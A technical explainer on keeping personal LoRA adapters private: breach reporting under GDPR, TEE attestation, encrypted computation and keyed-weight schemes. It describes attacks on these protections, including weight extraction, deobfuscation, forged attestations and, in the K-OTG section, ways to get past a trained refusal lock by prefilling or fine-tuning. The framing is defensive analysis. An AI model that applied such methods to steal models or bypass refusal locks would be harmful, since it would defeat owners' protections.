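The provider needs to find out quickly whether the thief can open the stolen packages. The key service's log is the best evidence. If someone copied ten million packages and the log shows 4,000 unwrappings without a matching user request, those 4,000 people need help first. If the thief took the wrapping key, the log won't show which packages were opened, because the thief can unwrap keys without using the service.

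The provider can then revoke the stolen credentials, replace the wrapping key and re-encrypt the current files. These steps protect against later thefts, but they don't affect a plaintext adapter that has already been stolen, and neither does retraining the owner's adapter.

The most useful thing for the owner to know is probably what the adapter learned from. An owner whose adapter covers film tags has little to do, but if it imitates their private messages, they should warn family and colleagues about requests for money in their name, and suggest verifying the sender by asking about something recent.

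### Is the adapter personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An adapter in a user's folder seems to meet that definition easily, because its purpose is to record how one known person writes or chooses.

An adapter file isn't necessarily anonymous just because it contains only weights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) held in its Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous, so regulators have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it, including probabilistically, and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries must both be insignificant, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on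 AI Models and Data Protection* lists membership inference among the methods to consider.

An ordinary personal adapter would probably not pass the test. An adapter trained to recall past chats reveals personal data by design, and personal adapters for film tagging predict their owners' choices far better than a general adapter does. The outcome is less certain for adapters that nobody can link to a person, such as the pool of adapter pieces in PER-PCS, and for adapters trained with strong differential privacy.

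Encryption doesn't change the answer for the provider, which can get the key. It may change it for somebody else. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus* explains that in *EDPS v SRB* the EU's Court of Justice looked at the means that a particular organisation is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. An independent recipient with an encrypted package, no key and no realistic way to get one could therefore argue that it holds no personal data. A cloud company that stores the packages on the provider's behalf probably can't, since Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) groups a controller's processors with the controller. (The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.)

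### Who has to be told

Article 33 requires the controller to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people too, unless it had made the data unintelligible to anyone without authorisation, for example by encrypting it. Article 33 doesn't mention encryption, but encryption still matters under it because it lowers the risk.

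| What the thief has | Report to the regulator? | Tell the users? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted packages only, with keys safe and good copies left | Probably not, but the provider must record the breach | No |
| Encrypted packages and the means to unwrap their keys | Yes | Yes, if the risk is high, as it would be for adapters trained on private messages |
| Plaintext adapters that hold only mild preferences | Probably yes | Perhaps not |

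The provider has to be able to defend its answer. Saying that the files were encrypted is not enough if the bucket decrypted them for anyone who requested them, or if nobody kept a log of the key service. The provider may also have to reassess if it later learns that the keys leaked or that someone has broken the method used to encrypt them. Losing the keys can itself be a breach, because it makes the data unavailable, though the risk is low if the provider can retrain the adapters.

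If an adapter is stored on a person's own laptop and the software's maker never receives the file, the maker is probably not the file's data controller under the GDPR. The GDPR also doesn't apply to people handling data for purely personal purposes. The owner may therefore never be told about the theft.

These rules may soon loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that controllers should report a breach to the regulator only if it is likely to cause a *high* risk, and should have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. The EU's member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept both changes, according to Lewis Silkin. They also kept the current definition of personal data and added an article on when data under a code name count as personal. None of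 this is law yet. Negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on November 24.

The change would matter most for the last row of the table. Currently, a provider that lost ten million plaintext adapters containing film and shopping preferences would have to tell the regulator. Under the proposal, it would not have to tell anyone if it judged the risk to be less than high.

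## Can the adapter stay secret while the model is running?

An adapter can stay hidden from the people who run the server if the processor keeps the whole computation in a protected area and the owner checks that area before releasing the decryption key. This slows the model by a few per cent. The protection depends on the chip's manufacturer being trustworthy and on nobody physically tampering with the machine. Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware, but so far it requires too much computation for ordinary chat.

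Once the server has loaded an encrypted adapter, A and B are in memory in plaintext, because ordinary arithmetic needs the actual numbers. Anyone who controls the operating system can read that memory. So can anyone who controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a cloud machine among customers.

### Protected areas and attestation

A trusted execution environment is an area of memory that the processor keeps closed to the rest of the machine and to its administrators. Intel's version for servers, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a trust domain. The processor encrypts the domain's memory and blocks reads from outside. The machine's operator still supplies the disk, the network and the computing time, and can refuse to run the domain.

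Remote attestation lets a user check whether a server has a trust domain, instead of taking the operator's word for it. As the domain starts, the machine records hashes of the software it loads, called measurements. A modified program produces a different measurement even if it keeps the same name. On request, the machine produces a quote, a signed statement of these measurements and of the platform's security version. The signature traces back to a certificate from Intel.

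### A private adapter in a trust domain

Li and colleagues, whose encrypted adapter package came up earlier, built a service in November 2026 that releases secrets only after attestation. The service involves a cloud operator, the adapter's owner and a client who wants to use the adapter. With a personal adapter, the owner and the client would usually be the same person, whose phone or laptop could do both checks.

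1. The owner's software connects to the service and sends a random 32-byte challenge.
2. The service hashes the challenge together with the public key of this connection, a session number, the caller's role, the service's name and a hash of the boot record. It puts the result in the quote.
3. The owner's software checks the signature and the platform's status, then compares the measurements with those of the version the owner has approved.
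4. It also recomputes the hash from step 2, using the public key that it actually sees on its own connection.
5. If everything matches, the owner sends the adapter's decryption key. The client makes the same checks on a separate connection before sending the input.
6. The service decrypts the adapter inside the domain, generates the answer there and returns it over the client's connection.

Without step 4, a dishonest operator could fetch a genuine quote from a real domain and show it to a user whose connection ends at an unprotected server. The quote would contain the domain's public key rather than the server's, so the two hashes would differ. The random challenge prevents the operator from reusing an old quote.

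A provider that stores wrapped data keys could have its key service run the same test and unwrap a user's key only for a machine that passes.

Li and colleagues tested the service on a rented cloud machine, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B and a rank-16 adapter that extracts booking details from hotel and restaurant dialogues. They started it once with a modified program that kept its old name and once with altered start-up settings. Both times the service failed the checks before the owner had sent the key or the client had sent any input.

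In all 400 dialogues, the protected service produced the same tokens as the model run directly. Both runs used the same code on the same processor, so this mainly rules out faults in the layers around the model. In a separate test, switching the adapter off changed the answer in all 144 comparisons, which confirms that the service was using it.

The service took 1.0094 times as long as running the model directly, averaged over 12 restarts. For the shortest requests, the ratio was 1.022. But the direct runs were inside the same trust domain, so these ratios leave out the overhead of the domain itself. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured that overhead for Llama 2 models, as well as the overhead of a similar mode on Nvidia's H100 graphics card.

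| Comparison | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' service against direct use in the same domain | 0.9% |
| Trust domain against an ordinary virtual machine | 3.0% to 7.0% |
| Trust domain against the bare machine | 5.5% to 10.7% |
| Trust domain against the bare machine, using two processors at once | 12.1% to 23.8% |
| H100 in confidential mode against an ordinary H100 | 4.4% to 7.5% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives a total slowdown of about 4% to 8% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. This estimate is rough because the two groups used different models and machines.

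### An out-of-date platform

Li and colleagues' test worked only because they loosened their security policy, and this weakness matters more than the test's speed. Their strict policy accepts a platform only if its status is "UpToDate", but their cloud machine reported "OutOfDate", so the owner's software rejected it and would never have released the key. For the experiment, they wrote a looser policy that accepted "OutOfDate" and kept the other checks.

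The status exists because protected areas have bugs. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Google and Intel of a TDX version that can move a running domain between machines. That version added nearly 35,000 lines of code. The reviewers found one flaw that let the host take over a domain completely and four that leaked confidential memory from the TDX software. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

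When Intel fixes such a flaw, it raises the component's version number, and attestation can then mark machines with the older version as less secure. An owner who accepts "OutOfDate" may be sending the key to a machine with a publicly known vulnerability. Li and colleagues don't say which fixes their machine lacked. A user who rents a machine from a cloud company can't install the fixes, so they can only wait, move to another machine or accept the risk.

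### Using a graphics card

Li and colleagues ran everything on an ordinary processor. That can be fast enough for one person's chat. Chrapek and colleagues found that Llama 2 with seven billion weights, running in a trust domain on a single server processor, still generated text faster than people read. The processor could also be cheaper for small workloads, where the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token. This cost advantage disappeared as the number of simultaneous requests approached 128, and a provider with many users will have at least that many.

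A confidential graphics card solves the speed problem but adds some exposure. Nvidia's H100 encrypts data sent between it and the main processor, but not its own memory, where the adapter would be. The later B100 also encrypts its memory.

LoRATEE, which Lin, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, works with an ordinary graphics card. According to Li and colleagues, it keeps the adapters and the nonlinear steps in the protected area and runs the base model's matrix multiplications on the card. The card never receives the adapter, but it does need the model's internal states, which the adapter has already influenced, so LoRATEE masks them before sending them to the card.

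Masking usually works by adding random numbers to the input. In the greeting example, the protected area needs W₀ times the input (1, 2). It adds the mask (5, −3) and sends (6, −1) to the card, which returns (5, 11). W₀ times the mask is (2, 7), so the protected area subtracts that to get the base model's scores, (3, 4). It then adds the adapter's correction, (2, −1), and "Hi" wins 5 to 3 as before. Real systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime so that a fresh random mask hides the input completely.

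But working out (2, 7) takes the same multiplication that the card was supposed to take over. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026), practical systems therefore prepare a small set of masks and their effects in advance, then mix them in new proportions for each request.

This shortcut can undo the protection. Suppose (5, −3) is the only prepared mask, and the protected area multiplies it by a new random number each time. For the input (1, 2), three times the first masked number plus five times the second is always 13, because the mask cancels out. An operator who collects enough messages can work out which combinations cancel the masks. Saini and colleagues used this method to recover the secret order in which the weights of one layer had been shuffled in a protected eight-billion-weight Llama model, which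 took about six minutes.

Saini and colleagues don't include LoRATEE in their comparison, so their attack doesn't show that it is broken. Anyone who wants to use LoRATEE should find out whether it reuses masks. The test of LoRATEE ran SGX, an older Intel technology, in simulation mode, which imitates a protected area in software without the hardware's protection. The test mainly measured how efficiently one server can handle many adapters. It provides no evidence about attacks on real hardware, and its timings leave out the hardware's overhead.

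### Phones and laptops

Many phones have Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into an ordinary side and a secure side. The secure side's software is built for small programs. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *TZ-LLM* that a Llama model with eight billion weights, rounded to eight bits each, needed 8.4 GB of memory on the secure side, while phones have at most 24 GB in total. A simple version that couldn't use the device's AI chip took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

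Their own design loads the weights just before the model needs them and gives the secure side temporary use of the AI chip. Compared with a similar unprotected version, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Most users would accept these delays, but the test ran on a developer's circuit board. Owners can't add such a system to their phones because it changes the operating system and the AI chip's driver. *ASGARD* (2025) reports a similar problem with earlier TrustZone designs, which either can't use such chips or require large changes to manufacturers' closed software.

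At 3.4 MB, the adapter alone fits almost anywhere, but protecting only the adapter requires frequent data transfers into and out of the protected area. An adapter on the query and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B acts in all 32 layers, so the data for each token would have to enter and leave that area at least 32 times. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that putting all of a model's adapters in a device's protected area causes excessive delay for this reason.

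Laptops have fewer options because manufacturers have moved protected areas from PC processors to server processors (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). A laptop's security chip can protect the key but is far too small to run a model. On most laptops, the decrypted adapter is therefore in ordinary memory, where malware with administrator rights can read it.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

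Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result without having the key. In principle, a server could run the whole personalised model this way. Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead at up to 10,000 times in both computing time and data size. They also point out that the encryption doesn't show whether the server did the right calculation.

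A cheaper method encrypts only part of the work. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) leave the adapter on the user's device and use the server only for the base model:

y = W₀ · [x] + B · A · x

The square brackets mark encryption. The device encrypts the internal state x and sends it to the server, which multiplies it by the public weights W₀ without being able to read x. The device decrypts the result, adds the adapter's part, applies the nonlinear step and encrypts the new state for the next multiplication. The adapter never leaves the device, so an attacker can't steal it from the server.

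Frery and colleagues designed this protocol for training, but it also works for inference. Its main drawback is the amount of data it transfers. The encrypted numbers take up 4.9 times as much space as unencrypted ones on the way to the server and 4.3 times as much on the way back. A list of 2,048 numbers, the width of the Llama-3.2-1B model they used, takes about 10 KB to send and 13 KB to receive. Passing one token through all the matrices in that model's 16 layers would transfer nearly 4 MB, more than the size of a typical personal adapter. At 1 MB per second, the transfer alone would take about four seconds per token, for a model small enough that many devices could run it without a server.

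**Secure multi-party computation** splits each secret number between two computers. To share the number 7, one computer gets a random number below 100, such as 52, and the other gets 55. These add up to 107, which is 7 if only the last two digits count. Neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. To multiply the secret by a public number such as 3, each computer multiplies its own share and keeps the last two digits, which gives 56 and 65. These add up to 121, which becomes 21. Multiplying two secret numbers requires the computers to exchange messages, and nonlinear functions require many exchanges. The method protects an adapter only if the two computers' operators don't cooperate.

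### How intermediate results give the adapter away

Some private-training protocols save time by revealing intermediate results that seem harmless. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) showed that these results can be enough to copy the adapter. In the paper's setting, a service provider trains its own adapter on a data owner's private examples. Three earlier protocols hide the examples from the provider but let the data owner see either the model's internal states or its scores for each possible answer.

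The data owner copies the adapter by model extraction, training a new adapter to match these results. Xie and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with rank-4 adapters for four classification tasks. A passive attacker used only the training examples, while an active attacker also used public sentences to get more results. The table shows how often the copy and the original chose the same label.

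| Task | Stronger attack, across the three protocols | Model trained without the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, business reviews and news topics | At least 93.9% | At most 92.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.9% to 93.0% | At most 72.4% |

The last column matters because two competent classifiers often agree anyway. The data owner could reach up to 92.2% agreement on the first three tasks just by training a model on their own examples, so 93.9% is weak evidence of theft by itself. The sentence task is better evidence, with a gap of at least ten points. The attack was much stronger when the protocol revealed internal states. The states from a single training step, on 32 film-review sentences, were enough to produce a copy that agreed with the original 99.2% of the time. When the protocol revealed only scores, the passive attacker gained little or nothing.

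A design that keeps an adapter's weights secret but sends its intermediate results unprotected has the same weakness. So LoRATEE needs its masks, and a flaw in the masking can be serious.

Xie and colleagues fix this by revealing nothing that depends on the adapter until training is over. The data owner runs the early layers, which have no adapter, and splits the results into shares. The two parties then do everything else on shares, including the corrections to the weights, and only the provider receives the finished adapter. Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

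Training on 32 short film-review sentences took 2.5 hours over a fast local network and about 28 hours over a slower, long-distance one. Each party exchanged 3.9 TB of data, more than a million times the size of a 3.4 MB personal adapter. The longer business reviews required 20.5 TB. A preparatory stage, in which a neutral third party hands out random numbers, adds about a quarter to these figures.

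VeilTune covers training, but its measurements give some idea of how much time and communication inference would need. Passing one batch of 32 film-review sentences through the eight protected layers took about 44 seconds on the fast network and required nearly 20 GB of communication, or about 600 MB per sentence. A chatbot would need to pass every new token through all its layers.

The roles in VeilTune also don't quite fit a personal adapter. The provider ends up with the adapter in plaintext, so a user who wants to hide it from the provider gains nothing. The parties could agree to give the finished adapter to the user instead, but the user would still need a private way to run it.

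### Attacks on protected hardware

Trusted execution environments are the only one of these methods that is fast enough for chat today, so it matters how they fail.

Encrypted memory can still leak information through side channels, because it hides the data a program reads but not always the addresses it reads from. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack in which the operator of a TDX machine recovers users' prompts from a running trust domain. The operator tracks which 64-byte sections of a table the tokenizer reads as it looks up pieces of the text. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals.

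This attack exposes the conversation, not the adapter. Multiplying by A and B normally reads every number in the same order whatever the input, so an observer learns little about the values from the addresses. Another kind of side channel might expose the weights. If the processor always encrypts the same value at the same address the same way, an observer can recognise when that value recurs there. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights using patterns in encrypted memory. Nobody appears to have tried this on a personal adapter.

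An attacker with physical access to a server can record the traffic between its processor and memory. Chuang and colleagues did this with a device they built for under $1,000, partly from second-hand equipment. Using repeats in the encrypted data, they extracted a key for signing attestations from a fully updated machine. With that key, they could forge a valid attestation for any computer, even one with no protected area.

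Li and colleagues' checks would not catch this. The forger can put the approved measurements and their own connection key into the quote, so every hash matches and the owner sends the decryption key to an ordinary server. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what their products protect against, and Intel has said it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only machines known to be in a secure data centre, or only particular processors from an approved list, but either way the user again has to trust whoever runs the building.

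The manufacturer is harder to check than the operator. Every attestation quote depends on Intel's certificates, and part of the code that verifies a machine's configuration is secret, so Google's reviewers could not examine it. Users also have to trust whoever approves the measurements. A matching hash proves that the approved program is running, but if the provider wrote that program and it secretly saves a copy of each adapter, attestation will still succeed.

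A protected area has to answer permitted queries, and the StolenLoRA experiments copied image adapters from answers alone. Li and colleagues exclude this kind of copying from their threat model, but their service requires each caller to sign with a credential, so a thief would have to steal the credential or use the owner's unlocked device.

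## Can a stolen adapter be made useless without a key?

Ordinary encryption makes a stolen adapter useless without the key, because the thief gets only random-looking bytes. Researchers have also tried building a secret into the weights or the serving software, so that anyone can read the numbers in the file but the model doesn't work properly without the secret. Most of these schemes protect a model whose weights the thief doesn't already have, so they do little for a personal adapter when the base model is open-weight.

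A thief who can read the numbers in an adapter file can study them, change them and combine them with the public base model. Protection must therefore prevent the thief from repairing the file as well as from using it unchanged.

### LoREnc: hiding part of the base model in the adapter

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Samsung method for protecting a base model and its adapters on devices that users control. The method works on finished weights, without further training. W₀ is a matrix of the base model, and BA is the adapter's correction, including its strength setting.

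1. Find the strongest components of W₀ with a singular value decomposition, usually the top four. Their sum is L. The device receives only W₀ − L.
2. Add L to the adapter, which makes its correction L + BA.
3. Decompose L + BA in the same way and withhold its strongest four components as the key, K. The remainder, B\*A\*, has the adapter's original rank.
4. Choose a random orthogonal matrix M, for which M · Mᵀ is the identity matrix. Store B′ = B\*M and A′ = MᵀA\*, which hides the regular structure that the decomposition leaves in the file.

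An authorised device gets K from protected hardware and puts the parts back together:

(W₀ − L) + B′A′ + K = W₀ + BA

The main measure for language models was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing L raised Llama 3's perplexity on Wikipedia articles by 8,793. With an adapter and its key, the increase was 0.000. The 8,793 figure is for the reduced base model alone, so it doesn't show what a stolen adapter can do.

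Ahn and colleagues measured the overhead on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The protected version had 0.19% more weights and needed 0.40% more computation. On a phone, they could time only one block of the model, which took 0.22% longer. Withholding 16 components instead of four made that block 19% slower.

They also tried to repair the reduced image model by fine-tuning it. Its score for matching pictures to prompts was 0.267 before the protection and 0.118 after it. One pass over 1,000 training examples raised the score to 0.159, and one pass over 100,000 raised it to 0.231. The larger run recovered about three-quarters of the lost score, though they describe the result as far below the original.

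The other test used Spectral DeTuning, an attack that Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) designed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* to reconstruct a hidden base model from several fine-tuned versions of it. LoREnc resisted this attack well, but in both tests the attacker doesn't have W₀.

### Why LoREnc fails with an open base model

A thief who can download W₀ does not need to repair the reduced version. The adapter's security then depends only on how much of BA is left in the stolen file, which follows from LoREnc's equations.

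Suppose W₀ has 10, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its strongest component, L, is the 10 in the top left corner. The adapter's correction BA has a single entry, 0.5, in row 2, column 3. Then L + BA is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This matrix has two components, with strengths 10 and 0.5. If the provider withholds the stronger one as the key, the key is exactly L and the file still contains BA. The final mixing does not change the product, because B′A′ = B\*MMᵀA\* = B\*A\*. The thief can therefore add BA to the public W₀ and get the full personalised model, W₀ + BA, without the key.

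The result is exact if BA uses none of the input or output directions in L, and every component of L is stronger than every component of BA. If the directions overlap, the key also contains part of the adapter. For example, if BA has a second 0.5 in row 1, column 3, the released file has 0.499 in row 2, column 3 and −0.025 in row 2, column 1, but almost nothing in row 1, so the thief gets only one of the two changes nearly intact.

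More generally, if L is much stronger than BA, the file loses roughly the parts of BA that use the withheld directions. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a correction in random directions would lose about 0.2% of its squared size. Real corrections aren't random, but Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, found in a GPT-3 layer that the adapter mainly amplified directions that the base matrix did not emphasise. This suggests the overlap with L is usually small.

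An unusually strong adapter would be safer. If the 0.5 in the first example were 12, the provider would withhold BA and release L, which the thief could already compute from the public weights.

Ahn and colleagues did not test this attack. They ran protected adapters without the key on the reduced Stable Diffusion, where image quality collapsed, but not on the ordinary version that anyone can download. LoREnc may still be useful to a phone maker that keeps its base model secret, which is closer to its intended use.

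### K-OTG: scrambling the model's internal state

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) combines a trained refusal with a scrambler in the serving software. The key is ordinary text at the start of the prompt, or a role that the service sets. The adapter learns from two versions of each example, one with the key and the normal answer, and one without the key and with a block marker in place of the answer.

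The scrambler acts just before the output layer, which turns the final internal state into scores for the next token. It reorders the numbers in that state, flips some of their signs and applies three reflections, using a new random pattern for each request. The software undoes the scrambling when given the right key. Otherwise, the live service returns the block marker without running the model.

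Khan tested K-OTG on two small models, with separate keys for general questions, code and maths. The right key unlocked at least 91% of prompts, and a wrong key unlocked at most 10%. Without a key, perplexity rose to around a million. The scrambler slowed Llama 3.2 3B from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens per second, though faster code could reduce this loss. The quality tests used only 20 examples each.

A thief with the adapter file can leave the scrambler out and still get normal answers. With the right key, the scrambling and its inverse cancel exactly, and changing the random pattern did not change the answers to six test prompts. The adapter therefore learned to give normal answers from unscrambled states, which ordinary software provides.

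The remaining protection is the trained refusal, which the thief can try to get past by finding the key text, preventing the model from outputting the block marker, writing the first few words of the reply for the model, or fine-tuning the adapter a little further. During training, unkeyed prompts also went through a fixed scrambler, so the model may not produce the marker reliably without the scrambler. Nobody appears to have tested how much effort it takes to get past the refusal. Some analyses, such as measuring the size of the weight changes, don't need the model to answer.

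Khan describes K-OTG as controlling access rather than keeping content secret, and warns that someone with access to the files can still copy the adapter. The method works only if nobody can bypass the scrambler. That may be true on a well-run server, where other systems use a key to decide which adapter to load, but a thief can bypass the scrambler on their own computer.

*Identity Lock* (2025) describes a similar trained lock without a scrambler. The fine-tuned model learns to answer only after a wake word that contains its name. This suits models that customers use through a provider's service, but someone who has the weights can retrain them and may be able to guess the name.

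### Passports and secret seeds

A passport is a fixed secret matrix C that the owner places between an adapter's two matrices during training, so that the correction becomes B · C · A. *SEAL* (2025) introduced this for LoRA. Before releasing the adapter, the owner splits C into two factors and multiplies one into B and one into A. The released adapter looks like an ordinary one and runs without a key. The owner, who kept the original B and A, can later recover C from the released file to prove ownership.

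*TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses passports to make an image classifier forget chosen classes. Each passport switches the same matrices A and B to a different set of classes, and an auditor can check which passport is in a released adapter. Such a passport could help someone show that a copy found online is theirs, but it doesn't stop a thief from using the copy.

A provider could instead leave C out of the file and treat it as a key. For the 3.4 MB adapter described earlier, C would have 16 numbers for each of 64 matrices, or 1,024 in total. The thief would already have A and B, and could try to fit those 1,024 numbers to a few samples of the owner's writing. In the greeting example, where the rank is 1, C is a single number that the thief could find by trial and error.

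In *PRANC*, Nooralinejad, Abbasi and colleagues (2022) build an image classifier as a weighted sum of random networks generated from a seed. The file holds only the weights of the sum. Even a slightly different seed generates very different networks, so they argue that the file is useless to anyone who doesn't have the right seed.

*Memorization for Good* (2023) uses a related idea to encrypt text. The sender trains a short list of numbers until a public language model reproduces a secret message, and a key determines how those numbers change the model's weights. The recipient needs the same key to rebuild the model and read the message.

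A personal adapter trained this way might be useless to a thief who has the open base model, because the file wouldn't show which weights to change. But the provider would have to train every adapter this way from the start, and nobody appears to have tested how well the personalisation would work. Each monthly retraining would also need a new secret pattern. *Memorization for Good* warns that if messages share a pattern, an eavesdropper could learn to translate the numbers back into text. The overall size of the numbers may still show how far training moved the model. In image adapters, this revealed the number of training pictures.

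### Training on a secretly transformed base model

Another option is to train the adapter on a copy of the base model whose internal numbers have been put in a secret order. In the greeting example, an adapter trained on a copy with the two internal numbers swapped would push the public model towards the wrong greeting. A real model with 4,096 internal numbers has too many possible orders for a thief to try them all.

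The tested versions of key-based protection are for image classifiers. Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022), in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*, transformed a trained model with a secret key so that it worked on images encrypted with the same key. On those images, it was as accurate as the original model was on unencrypted ones, and the key could be changed without retraining. *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2025) trained LoRA-style adapters on encrypted images. The adapters were more accurate than full fine-tuning, which reached 96.16% on those images, and had less than 1% as many trained weights. Neither result shows whether a thief could undo such a transformation in a language model's adapter.

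The best evidence on this question comes from systems that try to protect private fine-tuned models on users' devices. These systems disguise the weights before sending them to an ordinary graphics card, and keep the secret needed to correct the results in a trusted execution environment. The attack on reused masks by Saini and colleagues, described earlier, worked against one such system.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the disguises in seven published schemes all fit one formula:

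disguised weights = (W + S + R) · D · Π

W is the private matrix. S changes a few of its entries, R adds a low-rank mask, D rescales the columns and Π reorders them. Most schemes use only one of these steps.

The disguise is weak because fine-tuning changes the public weights only slightly. Suppose the public matrix has the columns (1, 0) and (3, 4), and the disguised one has (6.1, 8) and (2, 0.1). The first disguised column is (3, 4) at about twice its length. Zhou and colleagues compared several disguised versions of the same model to remove the masks, matched the columns with the public model, and fine-tuned the result on at most 1% of the original training data. Their copies averaged about 90% accuracy on classification tasks, compared with 91.1% when the same fine-tuning started from the undisguised private weights and 62.5% when it started from only the public model.

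*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that breaks ArrowCloak, the scheme designed to stop this kind of matching. The attack needs even less information, only the public model and the disguised weights. ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. Because all the columns share that vector, a singular value decomposition can find it. The attack then removes the vector, matches the columns with those of the public model and works out how much each one was rescaled.

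The attack correctly matched at least 99.92% of the columns. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. ArrowCloak's designers had argued that breaking it was as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography, but Liu and colleagues show that the argument runs in the wrong direction. The designers rewrote ArrowCloak to look like the hard problem, but they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem.

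Stronger disguises may protect adapters better. Zhou and colleagues propose one that also mixes rows and columns, which reduced their copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, no better than having only the public model. They tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to the new disguise, and they don't claim that it is secure in general.

A stolen adapter is harder to match than these models, because it contains only the changes and not a disguised copy of the public weights. This advantage is lost if the thief can also copy the transformed base model. The provider can avoid that by storing only the normal base model and converting each adapter back before use, but the transformation is then only a homemade cipher for the adapter file. Reordering also leaves every number readable, and different users' adapters resemble one another, so a thief might find the order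 by comparing several of them, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Another approach is to build the secret into the base model's original training. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes models in which a key rearranges some of the published weights to unlock extra abilities. The developer has to prepare for this during pretraining, because rearranging the weights of a finished model destroys what it has learned. A provider therefore can't add this protection to an existing model such as Llama.

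### Compared with encrypting the file

The table assumes that the thief has the adapter file and a public copy of the base model, but not the key.

| Method | What the thief gets | What it requires of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| LoREnc | Probably most of the adapter | Storing a key as large as a rank-4 adapter |
| K-OTG | Readable weights with a trained refusal | Special training, and about 40% less speed in the tested version |
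| SEAL passport | A working adapter | Training with a passport |
| Secret seed | Numbers that should not work without the seed | Special training with a new seed for each version |
| Transformed base model | Unknown for the adapter alone; similar disguises for whole models have failed | Converting the adapter or keeping a second base model |
| AES-256-GCM encryption | The file's length | Protecting a 32-byte key and decrypting 3.4 MB |

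Encryption is also the only method in the table that works on any finished adapter, doesn't change the model's answers, and relies on a cipher that cryptographers have studied for decades.

Ahn and colleagues reject encrypting a whole base model because the device would have to hold all of it in memory in plaintext. That is a reasonable concern for a 16 GB model, but a decrypted adapter needs only 3.4 MB. LoREnc doesn't avoid exposure during use either. The device needs K every time it runs the model, so malware that can read its memory could copy K along with the rest.

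A provider could still put a passport in an adapter and then encrypt the file. Encryption would protect the stored copy, and the passport could help identify the adapter if someone stole it after decryption.

Anyone offering a keyed adapter as a replacement for encryption should test the protected file on the public base model without the key, using the reuse score described earlier. A high score shows that the protection has failed. If the score is low, more testing is needed, because a thief would also remove any special software and fine-tune the adapter on samples of the owner's writing.

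## Who may load an adapter on a shared server?

A shared server should let users run only the adapters they own or have permission to use. It should choose the adapter based on the user's login, not a name in the request. The common programs for serving many adapters don't check ownership, so the provider has to add that check in front of them. The check doesn't protect a file that someone has already copied.

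### One base model, many adapters

Storing a separate merged model for every user would take far too much memory. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps one base model on the graphics card and all the adapters in the server's main memory, copying an adapter to the card only when a request in the current batch needs it. A server with 256 GB of main memory could hold about 75,000 adapters of 3.4 MB, so an intruder who could read that memory would get about 75,000 people's files at once.

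Batching makes this fast. In the greeting example, the card can multiply Anna's and Ben's inputs by W₀ in one operation. The software then applies Anna's A and B to her row and Ben's to his, and adds each result to the W₀ output for that row. S-LoRA served thousands of adapters from one card this way. Its throughput was up to four times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, which then had only basic adapter support.

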